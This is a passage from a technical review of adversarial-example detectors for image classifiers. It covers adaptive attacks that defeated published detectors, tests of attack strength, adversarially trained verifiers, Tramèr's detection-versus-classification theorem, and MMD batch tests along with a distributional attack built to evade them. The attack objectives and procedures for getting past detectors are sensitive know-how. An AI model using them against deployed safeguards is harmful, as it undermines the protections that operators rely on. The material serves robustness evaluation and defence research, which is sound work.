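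The same calculation holds on the other side of the boundary, so an adversarial image that stops $3\sigma$ past a flat boundary passes both tests, just as a clean image does.

Yu and colleagues reported that, against attackers who knew the defence, the detector caught at least 49% of attacks on ImageNet at a 20% false-positive rate. Their attack summed four loss terms, one for the classifier and three for the tests. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could minimise all four at once. They were also suspicious that two standard loss functions, which usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other, gave 8.5% and 32% at the same budget. The attack code used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When the classifier is confident, the gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$, so the attack hardly changed the image. The detector's own step count had the same flaw, and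 Tramèr and colleagues thought it would probably have worked better without the flaw.

Their replacement needed no combined loss. They made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ with 100 steps of PGD, then searched along the straight line back to the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

If $x_\alpha$ was too far inside the wrong class, they moved it back towards the boundary, and if adding noise changed the model's output too much, they moved it further in. If an image failed both tests, they started again with a new $x'$. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

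### Why the original attacks were too weak

These failures had fairly ordinary causes. Roth and colleagues tested their detector with the averaging method that had beaten the dropout detector in 2017, but kept an attack objective that left obvious traces. Yu and colleagues used a complicated loss and had a problem in their code. A third detector, for speech recognition, transcribes part of a recording and checks that it matches the transcript of the whole. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, which sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion, a sign that the attacks were flawed. Tramèr and colleagues' attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for a system without the detector.

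They warned against treating their attacks as templates, because someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. They also argued that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, the standard automatic suite, can't run directly on most detectors. Their own attacks were always simpler than those in the original papers, which made it easier to see why an attempt had failed.

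Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all of them doesn't show that every defence published in those years would have failed. They also stressed that some of these ideas might still improve robustness. But they selected the defences before running the attacks and reported every result, so a reader in 2020 had good reason to discount a claim of robustness that rested only on the designers' own adaptive attack.

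### Testing the attack before trusting the defence

Finding a better attack takes expertise and time. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a cheaper check on whether an evaluation deserves any trust. They plant adversarial examples in a modified copy of the defence and see whether the attack can find them. For each clean test image, the procedure is:

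1. Sample random points around the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the points through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points from the edge points perfectly. If this proves impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the clean image.

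The clean image counts as an inner point, so every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget. If an attack finds none of them, it has failed on a network known to be vulnerable, and its failure on the real defence is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also compared it with random guessing, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy.

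Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the researchers keep only edge points that the detector accepts, so an undetected adversarial example must exist. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted version therefore keeps only edge points that the detector flags, and the attack must find an input that gets flagged. To pass both versions, an attack must be able to steer the detector's decision in either direction.

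Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed, including one of a detector by Yang and colleagues that nobody had independently attacked. The original attack did not account for the detector, so it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also matched the features of a normal input. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 99% to below 12%.

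A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. One flawed evaluation passed because its attack worked properly but aimed away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images. Another evaluation passed because random guessing alone succeeded more than 75% of the time. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four attacks that had already broken a defence failed it, which suggests that stronger ones exist. The test is also hard to adapt to classifiers that compare likelihoods under generative models, as several of the density-based defences do.

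### Putting the attacker into the detector's training

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says the same cycle of defences and adaptive attacks continues. It names adversarial training as the approach that remains robust in practice, although it scales poorly to large models, doesn't transfer between kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on clean data. Detectors can be trained this way too. Metzen and colleagues retrained their detector against adaptive attacks in 2017, and Yin, Rohde and Kolouri built a whole system on the idea in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (2019).

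They train a separate detector $h_k$ for each class $k$. It should give a high score to clean images of that class and a low score to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them to raise the score:

$$\min_{\theta_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(h_k(x+\delta), 0)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\big[L(h_k(x), 1)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the detector's loss, with a target of 1 for images in the class and 0 for all others. During training, the attacker alters only the images from outside the class. The dog detector, for example, is trained on unaltered photographs of dogs, along with cats and ships that PGD has made as dog-like as the perturbation budget allows.

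Yin and colleagues compared this to a generative adversarial network (GAN), with the attack as the generator. If the attack's budget were unlimited, the altered cats and ships would eventually follow the same distribution as the dogs, and the detector could no longer tell them apart. The limited budget prevents this, so the detector keeps some information about where real dogs are common. They therefore treated its raw output as an unnormalised log probability of the image and class together. This gave them two systems. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier picks the class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. In the generative system, the detector with the highest score supplies the label, and the system rejects the image if that score is too low.

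They reported that an attacker needed an average $L_2$ perturbation of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The previous best results they cited, 3.68 and 1.1, match Carlini and Wagner's figures for the dropout detector.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand their attacks. They found no sign of gradient masking, and the designers' adaptive attack was simple and well motivated. Its one flaw was that, after fooling the classifier, it tried to raise the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. If the classifier predicts "ship", only the ship detector matters, so raising the dog detector's score wastes the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn and kept the best result. At a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated system and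 from 55% to 37% for the generative one.

Of the five detectors, only the generative system kept much of its robustness. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered its accuracy by only another percentage point, so its true accuracy under attack is probably close to 37%. But ordinary adversarial training, which uses no detectors, does slightly better.

### A verifier trained on its own failures

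Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who also developed the response-profile detector for vision-language models, trained a single second network instead of one per class. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), they leave the deployed classifier $f$ unchanged and add a verifier $g$ that judges its predictions. Training goes like this:

1. Train $f$ on 70% of the training data and freeze it.
2. For each class, select up to 256 activations in the late layers of $f$ that best distinguish clean members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. Their typical values on clean images form the class's "signature".
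3. Create $g$ as a copy of $f$.
4. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, choose a wrong class $r$ and use seven steps of PGD to look for a hard example $u$ within 8/255 of $x$.
5. Train $g$ to give the original label $y$ to both $x$ and $u$, while keeping its output on clean images close to that of $f$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 20 passes through the data, always attacking the current version of $g$.

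The search in step 4 minimises

$$\ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\,G(u, r),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term makes the classifier choose the wrong class $r$. The second makes the verifier lose track of the true label. The penalty $G$ grows as the activations of $u$ depart from the signature of class $r$, so the attack also has to make the image resemble a clean member of that class inside the network.

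Once training ends, the signatures are no longer needed. The classifier predicts a class $\hat y$, and the suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to that class:

$$A(x) = 1 - g(\hat y \mid x)$$

If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.08, the score is 0.92. Each predicted class has its own threshold, and about 5% of held-out clean images score above it.

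Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, on the house numbers of SVHN and on STL-10. They also attacked four simpler detectors, each with an attack aimed at its own score. Confidence is the classifier's highest class probability, and energy is a similar score that uses all of its raw outputs. The table gives the share of clean images that the verifier rejected, followed by bypass rates:

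| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images rejected by the verifier | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Verifier, $L_\infty$ attack | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, $L_2$ attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Confidence, $L_\infty$ attack | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, $L_\infty$ attack | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, $L_\infty$ attack | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations, $L_\infty$ attack | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

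The simpler detectors offered almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, their AUCs were between 0.006 and 0.03, so they scored nearly every adversarial image as more normal than nearly every clean one. The verifier had an AUC of 0.79 and caught 39% of the attacks at a nominal 5% false-positive rate and 22% at 1%.

Two further $L_\infty$ attacks, not used in training, had bypass rates within a percentage point of the first attack's. This is limited evidence of robustness, because one is a refined form of PGD and the other finishes with 80 steps of PGD against the same detector. Tramèr and colleagues had already warned that running several similar attacks adds little. The evaluation also gave each adversarial image only one target class. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes on every image, as Tramèr and colleagues did against Yin's system, would probably get more than 57% past the verifier.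 The paper doesn't report Zimmermann and colleagues' test.

The perturbation budgets may explain why the $L_2$ results look erratic. In training, each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by that amount gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1.74. The $L_2$ attacker could go up to 3.0, well beyond any perturbation used to train the verifier. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, so the same training budget reaches an $L_2$ length of 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept these images at full size, as the fourfold increase in processing time suggests, the $L_2$ attack on STL-10 was smaller than many of the perturbations used in training. The near-total failure on the other two datasets may therefore have as much to do with the size of the attack as with the change of norm.

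### A second robust classifier

In one ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the hard examples from training lowered the verifier's AUC from 0.82 to 0.01 and raised the bypass rate from 54% to 99.8%. The signatures were the only part of the method that explicitly described what clean data look like inside the network. Removing them improved detection, raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.83 and lowering the bypass rate from 57% to 51%, though it made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

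What remains is close to ordinary adversarial training. The verifier, a second classifier, learns to give altered images their original labels, and the system rejects an input when the verifier doesn't support the first classifier's answer. Clean data still set the thresholds, but the score doesn't estimate how probable the image is. Like any classifier, the verifier can confidently support a prediction on an input unlike anything in the training data. Yin and colleagues' detectors keep a closer link to the clean distribution, because all ten can give the same image a low score. When the researchers altered images without limit to maximise a detector's score, the results were recognisable pictures of that detector's class.

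A rough calculation suggests that the second network adds little robustness to adversarial training alone. The CIFAR-10 classifier is right about 93% of the time, and the system rejects 5.6% of clean images, so it accepts and correctly labels at least 87% of them. If 57% of attacks on those images succeed, the system withstands attacks on between 37% and 40% of the test set. Tramèr and colleagues put the figure for adversarial training alone at over 40% for a ResNet-18, the same type of network, at the same perturbation budget.

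The advantage on clean images may also be small. The verifier alone correctly classifies 86% of them, compared with at least 87% for the two networks together. The combination lets an operator protect an existing classifier without replacing it, which may justify adding a second network. To show that it also detects attacks better, Vashagh and Razavi-Far would have to compare it with a single adversarially trained network that rejects inputs when its own confidence is low, but all four of their baselines used the unprotected classifier.

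## Whether detecting is easier than classifying

The detectors that kept some robustness against informed attackers, Yin and colleagues' generative system and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, work much like robust classifiers. This is despite detecting an attack looking easier than classifying correctly under it, since a detector can refuse an input without working out what it shows. Theory partly explains the similarity. Adversarial examples can lie in the middle of the clean data, where measuring how typical an input is won't find them. Also, anyone with a detector that withstands all small perturbations could, given unlimited computing time, use it to classify correctly under perturbations half as large.

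### Errors among the clean data

The evidence that adversarial examples have low probability under the clean distribution comes mostly from attacks that don't try to stay near the clean data. Song and colleagues, for instance, found that all four attacks they tried lowered an image's likelihood. Such attacks usually drift away from the clean data because most directions lead away from it. But the classifier may also make errors on inputs from the clean distribution, and a more careful attacker could look for those.

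In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset on which they could check this exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere it is on. All points on a sphere are equally probable, so even a detector with perfect knowledge of the clean distribution would have no basis for rejecting one rather than another.

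They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. Then they ran PGD, but after each step they rescaled the point to its original length, which put it back on its own sphere. This attack found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error was 0.18, less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

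Errors can be this rare and still this close because of how area is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. Pick any direction and call it north. In $n$ dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 when $n=500$, so nearly the whole sphere lies in a thin band around the equator. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and its errors all sit around the north pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points on average. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere still reaches down to a height of 0.104, so a typical point is only about 0.1 away from it. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ on the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

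$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling the distance from 0.104 would take an error rate about 6,000 times lower, and even at one error in ten million the limit is only 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could work out by hand. After rotating the input to get $z$, it labels the point by whether $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ exceeds 1, so it is perfect only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. Training on a million points left 325 of the 500 coefficients outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can instead put all the length into one direction. If that direction's coefficient is 1.1, the sum for a point on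 the inner sphere is 1.1, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues saw "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example". A typical misclassified point lies close to a correctly classified one, whether or not anyone tampered with the misclassified point. A perfect detector does exist, which measures a point's length and rejects the point if the network's label doesn't match the length. But a defender who can measure the length doesn't need the network, because the length alone gives the right label.

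The spheres are an extreme case, and even there the weakness isn't inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method for building a near-perfect robust classifier for them from a modest amount of data. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found that geometry alone doesn't force errors to lie close to clean images. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. The errors of an ordinary network that got only 0.7% of digits wrong were much closer, at an average distance of 1.3.

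Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for errors on the data manifold of more realistic datasets. They used synthetic data with a known manifold, along with images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, for which the manifold has to be approximated. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, as the designers of detectors had assumed, but attacks constrained to stay on it also succeeded. Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold examples as generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on new clean images. Training on them improved accuracy on clean data.

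Informed attackers can therefore get past a detector of off-manifold inputs by looking for ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The detector may well make their search harder, but how much harder depends on how many of these mistakes the classifier makes.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem, which he released in 2021 and published in 2022, makes no assumption about where adversarial examples lie. It starts from a detector whose robust risk with detection at distance $\epsilon$ is $\beta$. This measure lets the system reject any altered input, even one with a single pixel slightly changed. Tramèr uses the detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything and whose robust risk at $\epsilon/2$ is at most $\beta$. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works like this:

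1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean input $x$ with label $y$ on which the detector is robust. The detector labels $x$ as $y$, and it either rejects or labels as $y$ every other input within $\epsilon$. An attacker now moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may return a different accepted input $x'$, but then

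$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon,$$

so the detector labels $x'$ as $y$ as well. Wherever the detector is robust up to $\epsilon$, the classifier is right under every attack up to $\epsilon/2$.

The search makes this classifier impractical. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine levels within $\epsilon/2$, which gives about $10^{2931}$ candidates. Gradient descent might find an accepted image quickly, and if the detector were robust, that image's label would be right. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to find an accepted image whenever there is one.

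Tramèr points out that engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 00000 for "no" and 11111 for "yes". It takes five flipped bits to turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to four flips but can correct only two. The message 11000 is two flips from 00000 and three from 11111, so the receiver reads it as "no". In the analogy, clean inputs are the codewords and adversarial examples are corrupted messages. Searching for a nearby accepted input corresponds to decoding a message as the nearest codeword.

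Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for distance $\epsilon$. The detector labels the input, then searches within $\epsilon/2$ for any point that the classifier labels differently. If there is one, it rejects the input; otherwise, it returns the label. A clean input on which the classifier is robust passes this test. Suppose an attacker could move such an input by up to $\epsilon$ and get the result accepted with a wrong label. The classifier would then have to give that wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input. But it gives the correct label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the clean input, and the point halfway between the two inputs (which always exists for $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ distances) is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier would have to give that point two different labels. The detector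 also rejects every clean input within $\epsilon/2$ of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean data is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Leaving computing time aside, then, the option to reject is worth a doubling of the perturbation budget and no more. Any limit on classifiers that holds regardless of computing time also carries over to detectors. If every accurate classifier for some task must fail on at least a share $\beta$ of inputs at distance $\epsilon$, every equally accurate detector must fail on at least that share at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's paper gives this distance as $\epsilon/2$, but his theorem supports only $2\epsilon$.)

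### A claim of 90%, in 2022 and now

Tramèr suggests using the theorem as a plausibility check and illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first claim is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Readers in 2022 would have been suspicious, because the best adversarially trained network without extra data reached about 79%. The second is a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. By the theorem, this detector implies a slow classifier that matches the first claim, but it sounds less remarkable because people expect detection to be easier.

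The best classifiers have improved since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these, and would be about 84% if accuracy fell linearly with attack size. On that estimate, a claimed accuracy of 90% would still exceed the best classifier's, but by about 6 percentage points instead of 11. The CIFAR-10 models in the review date from 2024 or earlier, so a stronger one may exist. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks a different network first on the same leaderboard.

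These figures leave detectors little room to improve on classifiers at 8/255. An ordinary robust classifier withstands attacks on 75% of the images without rejecting any. With unlimited computing time, the converse construction would turn the same classifier into a detector that withstands attacks on perhaps 84%. Yin and colleagues' generative system withstood attacks on 37% once Tramèr and colleagues had attacked it properly.

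### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr then applied the check to fourteen real detectors. Few of the papers reported robust risk with detection, so he often had to estimate it from other figures:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{clean error}$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ size of up to 4, at a false-positive rate of up to 20%. The classifier's clean error was 5%, so the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of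 another class, so an attacker could often substitute a different digit.

For twelve of the fourteen detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. The table gives some of the comparisons:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy with detection, as reported | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, $L_\infty$ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
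| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
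| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but those implied by Yu and colleagues' and Grosse and colleagues' results exceed it only by small margins. Newer classifiers still fall short of the largest claims. Lee and colleagues' results imply 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's imply 80% at 13/255. No CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's review exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255, and accuracy can only fall as the budget grows.

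One of the two detectors that passed the check was Roth and colleagues' noise test, although Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. A detector with no robustness can therefore pass, because the check finds only implausibly high claims of robustness.

It also treats each paper's results as a claim about the worst case. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Miller and colleagues argued that a detector doesn't need to withstand fully informed attackers. The theorem doesn't contradict the papers' measurements, but it can cast doubt on a claim of robustness before anyone has designed a better attack.

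### Certified detectors

Some defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, so evaluating them doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. For a given input, a certified classifier comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's label for it. Tramèr compared a certified classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 (not the group behind the expected perturbation score) with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%.

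We would expect this if detection allowed twice the perturbation budget, but two pairs of numbers could also agree by chance. Tramèr adds that the theorem is less informative about certified defences, because computing time matters there. With enough time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the budget.

Certification provides a fast, approximate version of the converse construction. The defender runs a certified classifier and rejects every input for which the classifier's robustness at $\epsilon/2$ can't be proved. If the classifier labels a clean input correctly and the proof succeeds, then by the halfway-point argument the attacker can't get a wrong label accepted anywhere within $\epsilon$ of that input. But proofs can fail even on inputs where the classifier is robust, so the system rejects more inputs than it has to. With Zhang and colleagues' classifier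 at 4/255, the system would accept and correctly label only 39% of clean images.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust detection, because a fast, robust detector would imply only a slow, robust classifier, and such classifiers may be within reach. Tramèr doubts that they are, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its failures occur on new images. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one synthetic task, a more robust classifier needs more data no matter how much computing time it has. Tramèr's construction uses the detector unchanged, so it adds no data. However, researchers have devised artificial tasks on which robust classification is possible but takes an infeasible amount of computation, and the theorem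 doesn't rule out a fast detector for those tasks.

The proof also covers only detectors that judge each input separately. The search in step 2 checks whether the detector would accept an input that nobody has submitted. The proof fails if that decision depends on the rest of a batch or on a user's earlier queries. Some guarantees for rejection do depend on a whole set of test inputs.

The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one small region of the image in any way. Suppose an attacker covers the top left corner of a photograph, and the search then alters the bottom right corner. Each change fits in a small patch, but a single patch containing both would have to cover the whole photograph. The detector's robustness to small patches therefore doesn't guarantee that it labels the result correctly.

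The theorem also gives no reason to think it is hard to build a detector that catches most attempts by attackers who don't know about the detector.

### When answers can differ

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of the paper by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, compares two kinds of defence against an attacker who may change an input by any amount. In defence by detection, the defender must flag any batch on which the published model makes too many mistakes. In defence by mitigation, the defender may give new answers and must flag the batch only if those answers aren't good enough.

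For classification, they prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defender who can detect attacks can return the published model's answers along with the detector's flag, which counts as mitigation. A defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by computing new answers and comparing them with the published model's. Let $r$ be the error rate that the defence allows. The defender flags the batch if the two sets of answers differ on more than $4r$ of the inputs. If the batch isn't flagged but the published model is wrong on more than $7r$ of the inputs, the new answers must be wrong on more than $3r$, which the mitigation's guarantee makes unlikely.

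Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this one needs no search, so it is fast. But its result about classification is weaker, because a defender who mitigates may still flag the batch and give no answer, while Tramèr's classifier has to label every input.

The comparison doesn't hold for generative tasks, where two good answers to the same prompt can look very different and a defender who flagged every disagreement would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task on which mitigation works and detection provably can't, given certain cryptographic assumptions. Each input has a difficulty level $k$, and a valid answer is itself an input of level at least $k+\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$. Answering at level $k$ takes about $k$ training samples. The attacker gives the model an easy input, then feeds each answer back as the next input until the model fails. A model trained on 10,000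 samples fails at around level 10,000. The attacker needs hardly any samples, because the model's own answers supply the harder inputs. The defender can mitigate the attack by drawing a few hundred fresh samples, enough to answer slightly harder inputs than the published model can.

Detection fails because half of the natural inputs are encrypted, and the attacker encrypts the hard input too. If the encryption is secure, no fast algorithm can distinguish the encrypted hard input from an ordinary encrypted input. Yet the attack fits the off-distribution premise almost perfectly, because natural inputs are almost never this hard. Their probability halves with each level, so an input of level 10,000 has probability about $2^{-10{,}000}$.

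## Judging many inputs together with batch tests and query histories

Tramèr's theorem covers only detectors that judge each input separately. A defender who collects many inputs before deciding can detect a difference in their average that would be too small to notice in a single input. Suppose a detection score averages 0 on clean inputs and 0.5 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. At a 5% false-positive rate, the defender catches only 13% of single adversarial inputs. The average of 50 scores has a standard deviation of 0.14, so at the same false-positive rate the defender catches 97% of batches that are entirely adversarial.

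### How a two-sample test works

The defender starts with a reference set of clean inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a batch of queries $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. The usual measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel $k$ that gives the similarity of two inputs, the standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

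The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the queries are clean, the three averages should be about equal, so the estimate should be close to zero.

To decide how large a value is suspicious, the defender runs a permutation test:

1. Compute the distance between the reference set and the queries.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and split them into two new sets of the original sizes.
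3. Compute the distance between the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $R$ times, and count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the one from step 1. Call this count $c$.
5. Compute $p = (1+c)/(R+1)$, and flag the batch if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, usually 0.05.

If the queries are clean and all the inputs are independent draws, the "query" labels are interchangeable, so the original distance is no more likely to be among the largest than any of the shuffled ones. The defender therefore wrongly flags a clean batch with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the clean distribution is. None of the density-based detectors offers this guarantee without held-out data to set a threshold.

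An example with one number per input shows how batch size limits the test. Let the clean inputs be 1, 2 and 3 and the queries 7, 8 and 9, and measure the distance by the gap between the two averages, which is 6. There are 20 ways to split the six numbers into a reference set of three and a batch of three. Only the original split and the one that exchanges the two sets give a gap of 6, so counting every split gives $p = 2/20 = 0.10$. The defender can't flag this batch at the 5% level, and couldn't even if the queries were 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000. With four clean inputs and four equally distinct queries there are 70 splits, so $p = 2/70$, or about 0.03, and the defender can flag the batch. Flagging a batch at the 1% level requires at least five of each.

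A larger reference set lowers the smallest p-value the test can reach. One query compared with 99 clean inputs can reach $p = 1/100$, and the test then amounts to PixelDefend's ranking of a single image against the training set. But the average of a very small batch is still noisy, so the test will detect only large differences.

### From pixels to activations, 2017 to 2021

Grosse and colleagues applied an MMD test directly to the inputs, using handwritten digits, descriptions of Android apps and medical measurements. They counted an attack as detected at a given batch size only if the test flagged all of 200 randomly drawn batches. For most attacks, a batch of 50 adversarial inputs was enough. The test needed 10 to detect an attack on a linear classifier, and 100 to detect one that changes a few pixels of a digit at a time. It couldn't reliably detect an attack on decision trees even with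 500 inputs, because this attack changed only about one pixel per digit.

They also tried testing each class separately, which reduced the number of digits needed to detect the few-pixel attack from 100 to 50. Their text and results table are inconsistent about whether to sort the adversarial digits by their true class or by the class the model predicts, which is the only one a real defender knows.

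Carlini and Wagner beat the test with an attack that made no attempt to evade it. Grosse and colleagues then acknowledged in a footnote that their approach is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, though they noted that these require more computation. The few-pixel attack had been an earlier sign of this weakness, since it raised the MMD only from 0.105, the value for ordinary test digits, to 0.14. A kernel that compares raw pixels gives little weight to the smaller changes that stronger attacks make.

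Gao, Liu and colleagues revived the method in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their version, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), compares the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer. It tunes the kernel on half of the data and runs the test on the other half. The tuning maximises test power, which is the probability of flagging a batch that contains adversarial examples. They also adjusted the test for adversarial examples that aren't independent of one another. They attacked SAMMD themselves with full knowledge of it, and concluded that it was robust.

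### Attacking a whole distribution

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, tested that conclusion from outside. Ordinary attacks were as easy to detect as Gao and colleagues had reported, with SAMMD flagging every batch once it had 30 to 50 images. Kaya and colleagues then designed an attack that alters a whole set of images together, so that their activations follow the clean distribution:

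$$\min_{\Delta} \; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{MMD}_i(X_g, X_0+\Delta) + \sum_{j} L(x_j+\delta_j, t_j)$$

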